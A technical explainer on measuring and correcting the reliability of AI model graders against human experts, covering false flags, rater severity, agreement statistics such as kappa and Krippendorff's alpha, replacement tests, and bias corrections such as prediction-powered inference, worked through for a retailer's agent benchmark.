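Google recommended several of these tests in October 2026. *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that the company advises teams to grade the same output repeatedly and measure the variation, compare the grader with human experts using statistics that correct for chance agreement, and use several graders. Under this guidance, each grader should judge a single criterion, and at least two different models should grade the same output. According to the report, Google considers large swings between repeated grades a sign that the rubric is too ambiguous.

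Google suggests that agreement between models can help teams notice worsening grades without immediate human review, but this fails when the models share a weakness. *When LLM judges agree, should we believe them?* (Podkopaev, 2026) recommends discounting graders whose outputs are highly correlated. Using different models is still better than repeating one. Apollo Research (2026) planted failures in records of coding sessions and got better results from averaging across models than from running the same model again. It also found that some models, such as Gemini 2.5 Flash, graded more harshly than others.

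### When most flags are false

A grader that looks accurate can still be wrong about most of the work it fails, if bad work is rare. Let b be the share of bad work, c the share of bad work that the grader fails, and f the share of good work that it fails by mistake. The share of its fails, or flags, that are correct is

bc / (bc + (1 − b)f)

The table applies this to 10,000 trials and a grader that catches 90% of bad work and wrongly fails 5% of good work.

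| Bad trials | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1,800 | 400 | 82% |
| 500 | 450 | 475 | 49% |
| 100 | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| 10 | 9 | 500 | 2% |

The grader is the same in every row. As bad trials become rarer, its correct flags fall from 1,800 to 9, while its false flags rise only from 400 to 500.

MagicSchool, which makes AI products for schools, had this problem with 21 model graders that each look for one kind of failure, such as excessive praise or a mathematical error. On 2,482 artificial test cases, the graders raised 4,002 flags, of which only 24 were correct (0.6%). After the company revised the graders, they raised 88 flags on the same cases, and 43 were correct (49%). Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues (2026), in *When Evaluators Cry Wolf*, describe three changes:

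- Most graders now run several times, up to a limit of five, and raise a flag only if every run fails the work. The first pass ends the process, which keeps the cost down. Cases with mixed verdicts go into a separate record.
- The team chose the model for each grader separately. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was best for many judgments about tone and teaching, while GPT-5.4 was better at checking structure and mathematics.
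- The team made many of the rubrics more lenient. Depending on the grader, a failure now has to be unambiguous, has to dominate the response, or has to be visible in the response as a whole and not in one item on a checklist. For example, the old rubric for excessive praise failed any response with three praising phrases close together, even if the praise was specific and deserved.

To check that the revised graders still caught serious failures, the team wrote 570 cases with obvious violations. The graders caught all of them. Before the revisions, the mathematics grader had caught only 73% of its cases.

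The improvement is probably real but less certain than the percentages suggest. People checked all 88 later flags by hand, but the team used fixed rules to dismiss some of the earlier 4,002 and may have dismissed correct ones. The team also tuned and measured the graders on the same 2,482 cases. It made all three changes together, so the results don't show which helped most.

Requiring several runs to agree before failing a trial makes a grader miss more bad work, and testing it on obvious violations cannot show this. Suppose the grader in the table runs three times and its errors are independent. It would wrongly fail only 0.0125% of good work (0.05³), but it would catch just 73% of bad work (0.9³). With 100 bad trials in 10,000, about 98% of its flags would be correct, but it would miss 27 bad trials, compared with ten for a single run. Failures that every run detects would still be caught,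 so the additional misses would be borderline cases, which MagicSchool's 570 severe cases do not include.

This trade-off suited MagicSchool, whose flags go to analysts with limited time and do not decide what students see. In the retailer's benchmark, requiring three runs to agree before failing a trial would let more bad trials pass and raise every agent's score. Where violations are rare, the retailer should keep the stricter single-run grader and have a person check each flag, as it already does for the identity criterion.

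### Expert graders

The retailer will use the experts' grades to judge the model grader, so it has to test the experts too. It can do this by adding a few trials to their workload without telling them which ones.

Some of the trials each expert grades should be hidden duplicates, shown again a week or two later with a different customer name and order number. If an expert makes random errors on a share e of trials, the two verdicts will differ on a share 2e(1 − e) of the duplicates. An expert who reverses 10% of verdicts is therefore making random errors on about 5% of trials. Ten duplicates would only detect gross inconsistency, because a single reversal could easily be chance.

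Others should be known-good work, such as conversations that the retailer's best staff handled. The human patches in METR's study, which the projects had already merged, served the same purpose. The retailer should also include a few trials with planted faults, since an expert who passes everything would make no mistakes on known-good work.

Experts should not see the agent's name or the model grader's verdict. If they know a new model produced the work, they may expect more or less of it, and if they see a verdict first, they may go along with it. After they finish, the retailer can ask them to guess which agent handled each trial (or whether a person did). If they guess much better than chance, hiding the name was not enough.

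Experts can also differ in how strictly they grade. If one expert passes 70% of 50 trials and another passes 56% of a different 50, the second may be stricter or may have received worse trials. Assigning trials at random makes a large difference in quality between the two sets unlikely, but the most direct test is to have both experts grade some of the same trials.

### The many-facet Rasch model

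Educational testing has a standard model for separating severity from quality. For pass/fail grades, the many-facet Rasch model is

ln(P / (1 − P)) = θ − δ − ρ

where P is the probability of a pass, θ is the agent's ability, δ is the task's difficulty and ρ is the grader's severity. If θ − δ is 1 and the grader's severity is 0, the trial passes 73% of the time. A grader with a severity of 1 would pass it only 50% of the time. For excellent work, with θ − δ at 4, the same two graders would pass it 98% and 95% of the time. Severity therefore matters most for borderline work.

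When two experts grade the same trials, their difference in severity is easy to estimate. Let q stand for θ − δ on one trial. The odds of a pass are exp(q − ρ_A) from expert A and exp(q − ρ_B) from expert B. If they grade independently, the chance that A passes the trial and B fails it, divided by the chance of the reverse, is

exp(q − ρ_A) / exp(q − ρ_B) = exp(ρ_B − ρ_A)

The quality of the trial cancels out, so the retailer only has to count the disagreements, without knowing which trials were good. If A passes nine trials that B fails, and B passes three that A fails, the estimated difference in severity is ln(9/3), or 1.1. That would be a large difference, but equally severe experts would produce a split at least this uneven about 15% of the time. The retailer should collect more shared grades before concluding that B is stricter.

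*Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2026) uses the model to separate the quality of AI outputs from the severity of their raters. *A Psychometric Framework for Context-Conditional Evaluation of LLM Tutoring in Programming Education* (Shin, Li and colleagues) applies a version to AI tutors, because raw rubric totals mix response quality with rater severity and criterion difficulty. For scores on a scale, the formula also subtracts a threshold for each step up. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) fits this version to human and model ratings of summaries.

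Model graders can differ in severity far more than trained people do. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compares 12 model graders on essays from ENEM, Brazil's university entrance exam. The strictest and most lenient were 219 points apart on a 1,000-point scale. On another set of essays, the model graders differed by 15% to 33% of the score range, while two trained human raters differed by about 1%. But one model grader did match an expert in a study of student writing that is also titled *Judging the Judges*. A builder who swaps one grading model for another should therefore expect the scores to change, and measure by how much.

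The model assumes that a grader is equally strict about everything, which may be false. An expert might be lenient about tone but strict about identity checks, and a single severity figure would hide both. *When Cut Scores Impact Human Ratings* reports that raters' severity can vary between score categories, and that this affects who passes. *Rating the Raters* (2026) recommends treating a poor fit as information about the graders, the items or the quality being studied, rather than adjusting the model until it fits.

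The severities are also only relative to one another. If all of the retailer's experts are too strict by the same amount, the model will estimate that the work is worse than it is. Known-good conversations can reveal this shared strictness, so the retailer needs them even if its experts agree perfectly.

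## Measuring agreement between model graders and experts

Test cases with known answers expose a grader's faults, but they do not show how often it is wrong about an agent's real work. To find out, the retailer compares the model grader's verdicts with the experts' on the 100 randomly chosen trials that both have graded:

| | Expert: pass | Expert: fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model grader: pass | 45 | 15 | 60 |
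| Model grader: fail | 5 | 35 | 40 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

The two agree on 80 of the 100 trials, but some of this agreement would occur by luck. If the verdicts were unrelated, both would be passes on 30% of trials (0.5 × 0.6) and both would be fails on 20% (0.5 × 0.4), so they would agree half of the time. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the gap between chance and perfect agreement the graders close:

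κ = (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.60

If the experts are right, the model grader passes 45 of the 50 good trials (a sensitivity of 0.90) and fails 35 of the 50 bad ones (a specificity of 0.70). Youden's J is therefore 0.60. Its 95% interval is wide, from about 0.45 to 0.75, because each rate comes from only 50 trials:

0.60 ± 1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1 / 50 + 0.7 × 0.3 / 50) = 0.60 ± 0.15

The agreement rate and kappa do not show whether the model grader errs more often by passing trials or by failing them. It made 15 false passes and five false fails, so it passed 60% of the trials while the experts passed 50%. If both kinds of error were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur only about 4% of the time, so the grader is probably lenient. The retailer can later use the same table to correct the agent's score.

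*Token Distribution versus Data Volume* (2026) reports a more lopsided case, in which a model grader and two people checked facts in meeting summaries. Where the two people agreed, 87% to 94% of the model grader's disagreements with them were false passes, depending on the criterion.

### When most of the work is good

Now suppose that the agent improves until 90 of the 100 trials deserve a pass, while the model grader keeps the same sensitivity and specificity:

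| | 50 good trials | 90 good trials |
|---|---|---|
| Both pass | 45 | 81 |
| Only the expert passes | 5 | 9 |
| Only the model grader passes | 15 | 3 |
| Both fail | 35 | 7 |
| Agreement | 80% | 88% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.60 | 0.47 |
| Youden's J | 0.60 | 0.60 |

Agreement rises and kappa falls, although the grader has not changed. Agreement rises because the grader makes fewer mistakes on good work, and there is now more of it, but a grader that passed everything would reach 90%. Kappa falls because unrelated verdicts would now agree 77% of the time. If p is the experts' pass rate and q is the model grader's, then

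κ = 2p(1 − p)J / (p(1 − q) + q(1 − p))

Kappa equals J when the experts pass exactly half of the work, as in the first table. For this grader, kappa falls towards zero as the share the experts pass approaches 100%.

J stays the same only if the grader's error rates do. A better agent may make mistakes that are harder to catch, so the retailer should measure the rates again after a large improvement. The estimate of J is also less certain when failures are rare. With only ten bad trials, its 95% interval would run from roughly 0.3 to 0.9.

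*AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) shows how far agreement and kappa can diverge. Three experts checked annotations that were nearly all correct. On average, two experts agreed on 92.6% of them, but kappa was only 0.067. The low kappa reflects real disagreement, because the experts agreed that most annotations were correct but hardly agreed on which ones were wrong. If two experts flagged errors equally often, these figures would mean that each flagged about 4% of the annotations and that only about one flag in ten matched the other expert's.

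Other statistics estimate chance agreement differently. In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026), annotators answered yes to one question in 11.8% of cases. Kappa for their answers was 0.411, while Gwet's AC1 was 0.846. Both figures imply raw agreement of about 88%, but the agreement expected by chance is 79% under kappa and 21% under AC1. A builder who chose between them after seeing the results could describe the same answers as moderately or highly consistent. Publishing the four counts avoids this problem because readers can calculate whichever statistic they prefer.

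Each statistic suits a different question:

| What the builder wants to know | Statistic | The retailer's first table |
|---|---|---|
| How often do the grader and an expert give the same verdict on this mix of work? | Agreement rate | 80% |
| How much better is that than luck? | Cohen's kappa | 0.60 |
| How much good work does the grader pass, and how much bad work does it fail? | Sensitivity and specificity | 0.90 and 0.70 |
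| How well does it separate good work from bad, whatever the mix? | Youden's J | 0.60 |
| Does it pass too much or too little overall? | Difference between pass rates | 10 points too much |
| How far can someone trust a single verdict? | Share of passes and share of fails that are right | 75% and 88% |

Sensitivity, specificity and J can only be calculated against labels that are treated as correct. When two experts are compared, neither expert's labels have that status, so a builder who wants to compare model–expert agreement with expert–expert agreement needs the agreement rate or kappa.

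### Grades on a scale

Ordinary kappa treats every disagreement alike. On a scale from 1 to 5, a 4 against a 5 counts as much as a 1 against a 5. Weighted kappa gives each disagreement a penalty that grows with its size:

weighted κ = 1 − (average observed penalty) / (average penalty expected by chance)

In the common quadratic version of weighted kappa, the penalty is the square of the difference between two scores, so it is 1 for a difference of one level and 16 for a difference of four. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) used this version for a five-level score. The model grader gave exactly the same score as a panel of five experts on 66.7% of the items and came within one level on 98.5%. The weighted kappa was 0.84, within the range of 0.74 to 0.90 between pairs of experts.

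A high weighted kappa is reassuring when the benchmark averages the scores. But if a 4 passes and a 3 fails, a one-level difference can reverse the verdict, so the builder should also calculate ordinary kappa on the pass/fail results.

Weighted kappa compares two graders. Krippendorff's alpha can handle more than two, and it also works when some grades are missing, as *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026) notes in a study of scoring students' responses. Its formula is

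α = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is the average disagreement between grades of the same item, and D_e is the average disagreement between grades drawn from the whole set regardless of item. The builder chooses how to measure disagreement, so alpha can count near misses as smaller disagreements, while Fleiss' kappa, another statistic for several graders, counts all disagreements equally. In *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026), three people scored a student-policy chatbot's answers from 0 to 2. For correctness, they were unanimous on 55.8% of the answers, and alpha was 0.687. Fleiss' kappa was lower because many of the disagreements were between a 1 and a 2.

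Reports should say whether a figure describes one person's grades or a panel's average. In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences*, alpha was 0.571 for a single annotator's grade, but the reliability of the panel's average was 0.802. If single grades have a reliability of r, the average of k grades has a reliability of

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

With r at 0.571 and three annotators, this gives 0.80. So a panel's average can be a good reference for a model grader even when each member is fairly inconsistent.

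### How well experts agree with one another

Researchers often treat expert–expert agreement as a ceiling for model–expert agreement. A model–expert agreement of 80% would be excellent if two experts agreed 81% of the time, but poor if they agreed 99% of the time.

GDPval counted half an agreement when one grader called a tie and the other had a clear preference. Its model grader agreed with the experts 65.7% of the time, and the experts agreed with one another 70.8% of the time. A grader that called every comparison a tie would score at least 50%, so the model grader's improvement over that baseline was at most about three quarters of the experts'. The model grader agreed with the experts less often on work by capable OpenAI models. This may be partly because it ran on GPT-5 and was biased towards related models, but capable models' work is also harder to distinguish from a professional's.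 Each comparison takes an expert over an hour, so checking the grader on even a modest sample requires many hours of expert work.

In MKA, by contrast, Singh and colleagues found that the model grader agreed with the experts on 96.2% of single criteria, and the experts agreed with one another on 99.8%. They describe the grader's agreement as 96.4% of the ceiling set by the experts. The gap of 3.6 percentage points is smaller than the five points in GDPval, but it is much larger relative to how often the experts disagreed. The model grader in MKA disagreed with an expert roughly 20 times as often as another expert did, compared with about 1.2 times in GDPval. Because MKA's experts hardly ever disagreed, nearly all of the grader's 3.8% disagreement is its own error.

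The grader's error rates were low when measured against the majority of the experts: it passed 7.1% of the criteria that should have failed and failed 2.1% of those that should have passed, for a J of 0.91. The study covered 50 tasks and only criteria with weights of 3 to 5, so the figures may not apply to minor formatting checks. The researchers also removed some criteria that the work had passed, to balance passes and fails.

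Agreement also depends on whether it is measured per criterion or per task. With an error rate of 3.8%, the grader would make two or three mistakes on a typical MKA task, which has about 71 criteria. Its weighted task scores still correlated at 0.966 with the experts', because a few misgraded criteria barely change an average. The retailer passes a trial only if the trial meets every criterion, so one mistake can change the verdict. The retailer should therefore measure agreement on the final verdict as well as on each criterion.

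#### Why a good grader can exceed the ceiling

Expert–expert agreement is not a true upper limit. Suppose that every comparison has a right answer and that each expert independently finds it with probability a. Two experts agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability

a² + (1 − a)²

Ignoring ties, GDPval's 70.8% agreement between experts would imply that each expert is right about 82% of the time (a ≈ 0.82). A perfect grader would then agree with a single expert 82% of the time, well above the supposed ceiling of 70.8%. By the same reasoning, the model grader's 65.7% agreement with experts would mean that it is right about 74% of the time, so it would trail the experts by eight points in accuracy, compared with five in agreement. These figures are only illustrations, because the GDPval experts also judged style and some of their comparisons may have had no right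 answer.

*Leveraging a four-quadrant approach for evaluating Redpine Science* (2026) reports model graders that exceeded the ceiling set by agreement between experts. Kappa between a model grader and an expert averaged 0.59 for one model and 0.55 for the other, compared with 0.48 between two experts. The researchers did not conclude that the models were better than the experts, because part of the difference came from the experts' disagreements with one another. They had also decided in advance to call a grader adequate only if the experts' alpha met floors of 0.80 and 0.667, and it reached only 0.53 on one question and 0.49 on another. Setting this condition in advance is good practice because the standard for a model grader is easy to meet when the experts are noisy.

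#### Making the comparison fair

A common mistake is to measure how often the model grader agrees with the experts' majority verdict, but use agreement between two individual experts as the ceiling. This favours the model because the majority is less noisy than any one expert. If each expert is right 82% of the time, two experts would agree on 71% of trials, but a fourth expert would agree with the majority of the other three on 77%. An expert no more accurate than the others would therefore appear to exceed the ceiling by six points.

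*When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) describes two fairer comparisons. The first compares how well the model agrees with the pooled grade with how well a held-out person agrees with the median of the others. The second treats the model as another rater and compares its average agreement with individual people with the average agreement between pairs of people. The study also reports results separately for items on which people agreed fully, partly or hardly at all.

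This separation is useful because agreement depends heavily on how difficult the items are. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found that two experts agreed 93% of the time on texts that several language models labeled similarly, but only 60% of the time on texts where the models disagreed. If a builder tests the model grader on a random sample, measuring the ceiling on easy trials will lead them to underrate the grader, and measuring it on hard trials will lead them to overrate it.

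Estimating the ceiling also requires enough data. In *Auto-Features* (2026), a study of car adverts, kappa was 0.682 between the model and a person and 0.641 between two people. The figure for two people came from only 108 tasks that both had labelled, while the model had relabelled all 1,301. The intervals overlapped, and the researchers claimed only that the model was as reliable as another human annotator. If two of the retailer's experts agreed on 90% of the trials they shared, the margin of error would be about 11 percentage points with 30 shared trials and six with 100.

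### Agreement under a shared rubric

Agreement varies with the type of criterion, even for the same grader. In Yao, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *TimeSage-EV*, agents analyse time series such as crop stocks and write reports on them. A person and a model grader independently labelled 300 of GPT-5.4's outputs:

| Question about the report | Agreement | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Does it mention each key point? | 94.5% | 0.882 |
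| Does the evidence support each claim? | 98.4% | 0.917 |
| Is the writing clear, organised and suitable? | 76.0% | 0.665 |

The researchers suggest that the third figure is lower because writing quality is more subjective. This is plausible, but only one person labelled each output, so the study doesn't show how often experts agree with each other. Two experts might also agree on writing quality 76% of the time, or as much as 95%, in which case the model grader would need replacing.

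People can disagree much more when they have no common rubric. Patel, Hosanagar and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines*, asked three people with experience of grading business-school work to check a model grader's scores. Each person wrote their own rubric, graded the answer against it, and only then saw the automated rubric and score. On the ten answers that all three graded, their scores had a correlation of 0.54 with the model grader's. The model grader's scores were 6.4 percentage points higher on average, and were within ten points of a person's score 40% of the time. Two people's scores were that close 46.7% of the time, and the three people's scores for one answer ranged from 0% to 100%.

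Ten answers are too few to support firm conclusions. The true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about zero to almost 0.9, and the difference between 40% and 46.7% is two pairs of scores out of 30. The graders later considered 96% of the automated scores acceptable or mainly acceptable, but this is weaker evidence than their independent scores, because they had already seen the model's reasoning and because a standard that accepts "mainly acceptable" scores is easy to meet.

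The study is still valuable because its business graders first had to decide what a good answer should contain, a step that most comparisons leave out. MKA's experts only had to apply the criteria they received. The business graders' rubrics averaged 10.7 criteria, and two people's rubrics for the same question differed by 3.6 criteria on average. The tasks differ in other ways, so the contrast with MKA does not measure the effect of a shared rubric. But it does show why near-perfect agreement on single criteria does not establish whether those criteria are the right ones.

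Splitting a rubric more finely can raise agreement even if no grader improves. Suppose the retailer's graders agree in 80% of trials on whether the agent's explanation matched the policy. If the retailer adds nine trivial criteria on which the graders always agree, such as whether the agent greeted the customer, average agreement rises to 98%, but the graders are no more reliable on the only difficult question.

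Clearer rubric wording can also make model graders agree more with one another without making them agree more with people. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) found this when it compared original rubrics with clarified ones written without human labels, using five model graders on summaries, health answers and dialogue. In *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026), kappa was about 0.6 between models but only 0.17 between two human annotators, one of whom was not an expert. A builder who checked only the agreement between models would have thought the labels were well defined. The researchers recommend using fewer labels with checkable conditions, and requiring a minimum level of human agreement before scoring any model grader.

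Even a rubric that works well for people may not measure the same thing when a model applies it. *Rating the Raters* found that, on a hate speech scale, language models were more lenient than people and treated some items differently. The best way to check the rubric itself is to compare its results with judgments made without it. The retailer already asks its experts for objections that the rubric doesn't cover, and it could also ask for their overall opinion before showing them the criteria.

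### When more than one verdict is defensible

Some disagreements remain because both verdicts are reasonable. Suppose the agent correctly refuses a refund but mentions only one of the two policy rules that forbid it. The criterion requires a reason that agrees with the policy but doesn't say whether one rule is enough. One expert passes the trial and another fails it, although each might accept the other's reading.

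*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) distinguishes two ways to collect grades when more than one may be reasonable. In forced choice, a rater must select one option, while in a response set, the rater selects every reasonable option, so the answer can be pass, fail or both. Forced choice loses information when the question is underspecified, because an even split between passes and fails could mean that half the experts firmly reject the work or that all of them would accept either verdict.

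Forcing experts to choose one verdict when two are defensible can make a model grader look worse than it is. If 20% of trials have two defensible verdicts and experts choose between them at random, a grader that never gives an indefensible verdict will agree with an expert on only 90% of trials. If experts instead record every verdict they consider defensible (a response set), the builder can count a verdict as wrong only if it falls outside the set. A grader cannot fail on a trial where the experts accept both verdicts, so the builder should report the number of such trials and calculate sensitivity and specificity on the rest. If experts accept both verdicts on many trials, the criterion needs clearer wording.

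### Testing whether a model can replace an expert

Agreement statistics do not provide a rule for deciding whether a model can do an expert's job. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose one that uses at least three people and between 50 and 100 randomly chosen items. It asks whether the model matches the group as well as a member of the group does:

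1. All the experts and the model grade the same items.
2. Leave out one expert. For each item, calculate the share of the remaining experts who gave the same grade as the model, and the share who gave the same grade as the expert left out. For numerical scores, use the distance from the remaining experts' scores instead.
3. Count the items on which the model matched the others at least as well as the expert did, and those on which the expert did at least as well as the model. A tie counts for both.
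4. Test whether the model's share of such items is significantly greater than the expert's share minus a margin, ε. The margin allows for the fact that a model is cheaper. If the model passes, it "wins" against that expert.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for every expert, with a correction for running several tests.
6. Accept the model as a replacement if it wins against at least half of the experts.

Suppose three experts grade the retailer's 100 trials. With expert A left out, the model and A match the other two experts equally well on 80 trials, A matches them better on 12, and the model does so on eight. A's share is 92% and the model's is 88%. The model cannot win with ε at 0, because A did better. With ε at 0.2, the value that Calderon and colleagues recommend for experts according to the Redpine study, the model wins easily:

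t = (0.04 − 0.20) / 0.045 = −3.6

Here 0.04 is A's lead and 0.045 is its standard error. The model would win even with a 15 to 5 split in A's favour if the results for the other two experts were similar. The choice of ε can therefore decide the outcome, so the retailer should set ε before looking at the grades.

The test is easier for a model to pass when experts disagree, as the Redpine study points out. When one of three experts is left out and the other two give opposite pass/fail grades, the model and the left-out expert each match exactly one of them, so the trial is always a tie. More ties reduce the lead an expert can have over the model. If the model and all three experts guess at random, neither the model nor the experts have an advantage, and with ε at 0.2 the model would usually pass. The test is therefore informative only if the experts agree reasonably well.

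Passing with no margin (ε = 0) is stronger evidence. In *LEXam* (2025), a benchmark of law exams, an ensemble of models won against all three experts this way on 50 answers, but the experts' own weighted kappa was only 0.49. An ensemble also tends to score near the middle of the range of opinion, so it may match the average of two experts better than a third expert does, even if it understands the law no better.

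Passing the test also doesn't guarantee an accurate benchmark score. In the retailer's example, most of the 12 trials on which expert A did better could be false passes, in which case the model would overstate the agent's success rate. The test can justify using the model in place of one expert, but the retailer still needs its table of false passes and false fails.

### How many trials experts must share

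Calderon and colleagues' test requires the same experts to grade every item, which is often impractical. Support staff work different shifts, and some may have time for only 20 trials. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. It needs at least three human grades for each item, but the graders can differ from item to item.

The procedure draws items at random from the graded set, with repeats allowed, until the sample is as large as the original. For each item, it picks three human grades and makes a second panel by replacing one of them with the model's grade. It then calculates Krippendorff's alpha for the all-human panels and for the mixed ones. After many repetitions, the model passes if the mixed panels' alpha is reliably no more than a small margin below the human panels' alpha. The default margin for panels of three is

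0.1 × (1 − human alpha)

If the human alpha is 0.60, the margin is 0.04, so the model has to keep the mixed panels' alpha above 0.56. Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only if the human alpha is at least 0.2. That is low for a benchmark, and the margin grows as experts disagree more, so the retailer should set a higher minimum.

In simulations where the researchers set each grader's accuracy, the new test made more correct decisions than Calderon and colleagues' version, and about 100 items were often enough. The researchers also ran the test on 20 real datasets with 18 models. With the default prompt, the models passed in 71 of 201 model-dataset combinations (35%). With the best of five prompting methods for each model, they passed in 95 (47%), though this gave each model several chances to pass. The results depended mainly on the task, so success on someone else's benchmark is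 little reason to trust a model with refunds.

The retailer's sample of 100 trials is about the right size, but one grade each is not enough for this test. Three grades per trial would take 50 hours instead of 17. Six experts could share the work by grading 50 trials each, and no two would need to grade the same set.

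## Correcting model-graded scores with a sample of expert grades

The retailer now has model grades for all 1,000 trials and expert grades for 100 of them. The model grader passed 558 of the other 900 trials, or 62%. That is probably too high, because the model grader was more lenient than the experts on the 100 trials they both graded. Several formulas combine the two sets of grades to estimate the pass rate if experts had graded every trial.

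The formulas apply to the model grader's single pass-or-fail verdict, but the retailer's task score also requires a pass from the code grader. To correct that score, the retailer would multiply the model's and the expert's verdicts each by the code grader's verdict, then use the same formulas.

### Why the raw pass rate is biased

False passes raise the raw pass rate and false fails lower it. If θ is the true pass rate, q₁ the sensitivity and q₀ the specificity, the expected raw pass rate is

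p = q₁θ + (1 − q₀)(1 − θ)

For the retailer's grader, q₁ is 0.90 and q₀ is 0.70.

The usual 95% interval for 62% of 900 trials runs from 58.8% to 65.2%. It looks precise only because it leaves out the grader's errors. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues simulated a grader with these error rates. The uncorrected intervals almost never contained the true rate, except at the few true rates where the two kinds of error nearly cancel.

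A high agreement rate with experts gives little protection against errors in an agent's overall score. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) shows that if a grader agrees with experts on a share r of the trials, the score can still be off by up to 1 − r in either direction. At 80% agreement, one agent's score can be off by up to 20 points, and the gap between two agents by up to 40.

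They also prove that raw scores on yes-or-no questions can rank agents in exactly the reverse order of their accuracy. This happens when the grader marks answers by comparing them with its own, and every agent correctly answers all the questions the grader does, plus others. On those other questions, the agent's correct answer differs from the grader's, so it counts as a mistake.

### The Rogan-Gladen correction

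In 1978, Rogan and Gladen solved the same problem for medical screening, where an imperfect test gives a distorted picture of how common a disease is. Their correction rearranges the formula for p to find θ:

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

The denominator is Youden's J. For the retailer, the estimate is (0.62 + 0.70 − 1) / 0.60 = 0.533.

The division is necessary because the grader's errors compress real differences. With J at 0.6, a rise of ten points in the true pass rate raises the raw rate by only six. But dividing by J also magnifies every sampling error:

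variance = [p(1 − p)/N + (1 − θ)²q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ²q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / J²

N is the number of trials with only a model grade (900), and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of bad and good trials in the expert-graded sample (50 each). With the sample's values of 0.5 for θ and 0.6 for p, the standard error is 0.070. Uncertainty about specificity contributes 59% of the variance, uncertainty about sensitivity 25%, and the 900 model grades only 15%, so more model grades would improve the estimate very little.

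The formula can also give impossible pass rates. If the model grader had passed fewer than 30% of the trials, the estimate would be negative. Lee and colleagues cut their intervals off at 0 and 1. They also add one success and one failure to the counts behind each error rate, which makes the intervals more reliable in small samples.

A standard error of 0.070 is worse than the 0.050 that the retailer would get from the 100 expert grades alone. Rogan-Gladen uses those grades only to estimate the model grader's error rates, and does not use the fact that the experts passed 50 of 100 randomly chosen trials. It suits a sample whose pass rate does not indicate the pass rate across all trials, such as one chosen to contain equal numbers of good and bad trials.

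### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI), which dates from 2023, measures the model grader's average error on the expert-graded sample and subtracts it from the raw pass rate:

θ = p₉₀₀ − (p₁₀₀ − e₁₀₀)

Here p₉₀₀ and p₁₀₀ are the model grader's pass rates on the two sets of trials, and e₁₀₀ is the experts' pass rate. The estimate is 0.62 − (0.60 − 0.50) = 0.520. It is unbiased if the sample is random, because the model grader's average error should then be the same in both sets.

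The variance has one part for each set:

variance = p(1 − p)/N + (variance of model verdict minus expert verdict)/n

In the sample of n = 100 trials, the model verdict minus the expert verdict is +1 on 15 trials, −1 on five and 0 on the other 80, so the variance of the difference is 0.20 − 0.10² = 0.19. The standard error is √(0.24/900 + 0.19/100) = 0.047.

The same estimate can start from the experts instead: 0.50 + (0.62 − 0.60) = 0.52. The experts passed 50% of their sample, but the other 900 trials look two points better to the model grader, so PPI adds two points. That takes the model grader at face value. The tuned version, PPI++, multiplies the adjustment by a factor λ:

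θ = e₁₀₀ + λ(p₉₀₀ − p₁₀₀)

With λ at 0, only the experts count, and with λ at 1, the formula is ordinary PPI. The factor is a reliability weight for the model grader, and the data determine its best value. The variance is

variance = Var(Y)/n + λ²Var(M)(1/n + 1/N) − 2λCov(Y, M)/n

where Y is the expert's verdict and M the model grader's. It is smallest when

λ = Cov(Y, M) / [Var(M)(1 + n/N)]

The covariance is 0.45 − 0.50 × 0.60 = 0.15, and the variance of M is 0.60 × 0.40 = 0.24. These values give a λ of 0.5625, an estimate of 0.511 and a standard error of 0.041.

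There is a simpler way to reach the same estimate. The experts passed 45 of the 60 trials that the model grader passed (75%) and five of the 40 that it failed (12.5%). The model grader passed 618 of all 1,000 trials. If the experts would pass the same shares everywhere, the overall rate is

0.618 × 0.75 + 0.382 × 0.125 = 0.511

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that with pass/fail grades and a large random sample, no standard estimator is more precise than this one, and that PPI++ with the best factor is equally precise. It also proves that ordinary PPI is more precise than Rogan-Gladen unless the grader is perfect.

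| Method | Factor on the two-point difference | Estimate | Standard error | 95% interval | Expert grades needed for the same precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pass rate | – | 0.620 | – | – | – |
| Rogan-Gladen | 1.67 | 0.533 | 0.070 | 0.396 to 0.671 | 51 |
| PPI | 1 | 0.520 | 0.047 | 0.429 to 0.611 | 115 |
| PPI++ | 0.5625 | 0.511 | 0.041 | 0.431 to 0.591 | 151 |
| Experts alone | 0 | 0.500 | 0.050 | 0.402 to 0.598 | 100 |

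Rogan-Gladen fits the same pattern with a factor of 1/J. The four estimates differ only in how much they adjust for a two-point difference that could easily be due to chance, and their intervals overlap almost completely. The retailer should choose PPI++ for its precision, and do so before seeing which method gives the agent the best score.

The advantage of PPI++ is largest when the grader is poor. In simulations by Chen and colleagues, its confidence intervals were typically 35% to 55% narrower than those of PPI. When the grader's sensitivity and specificity were both 0.6, Rogan-Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as those of PPI++.

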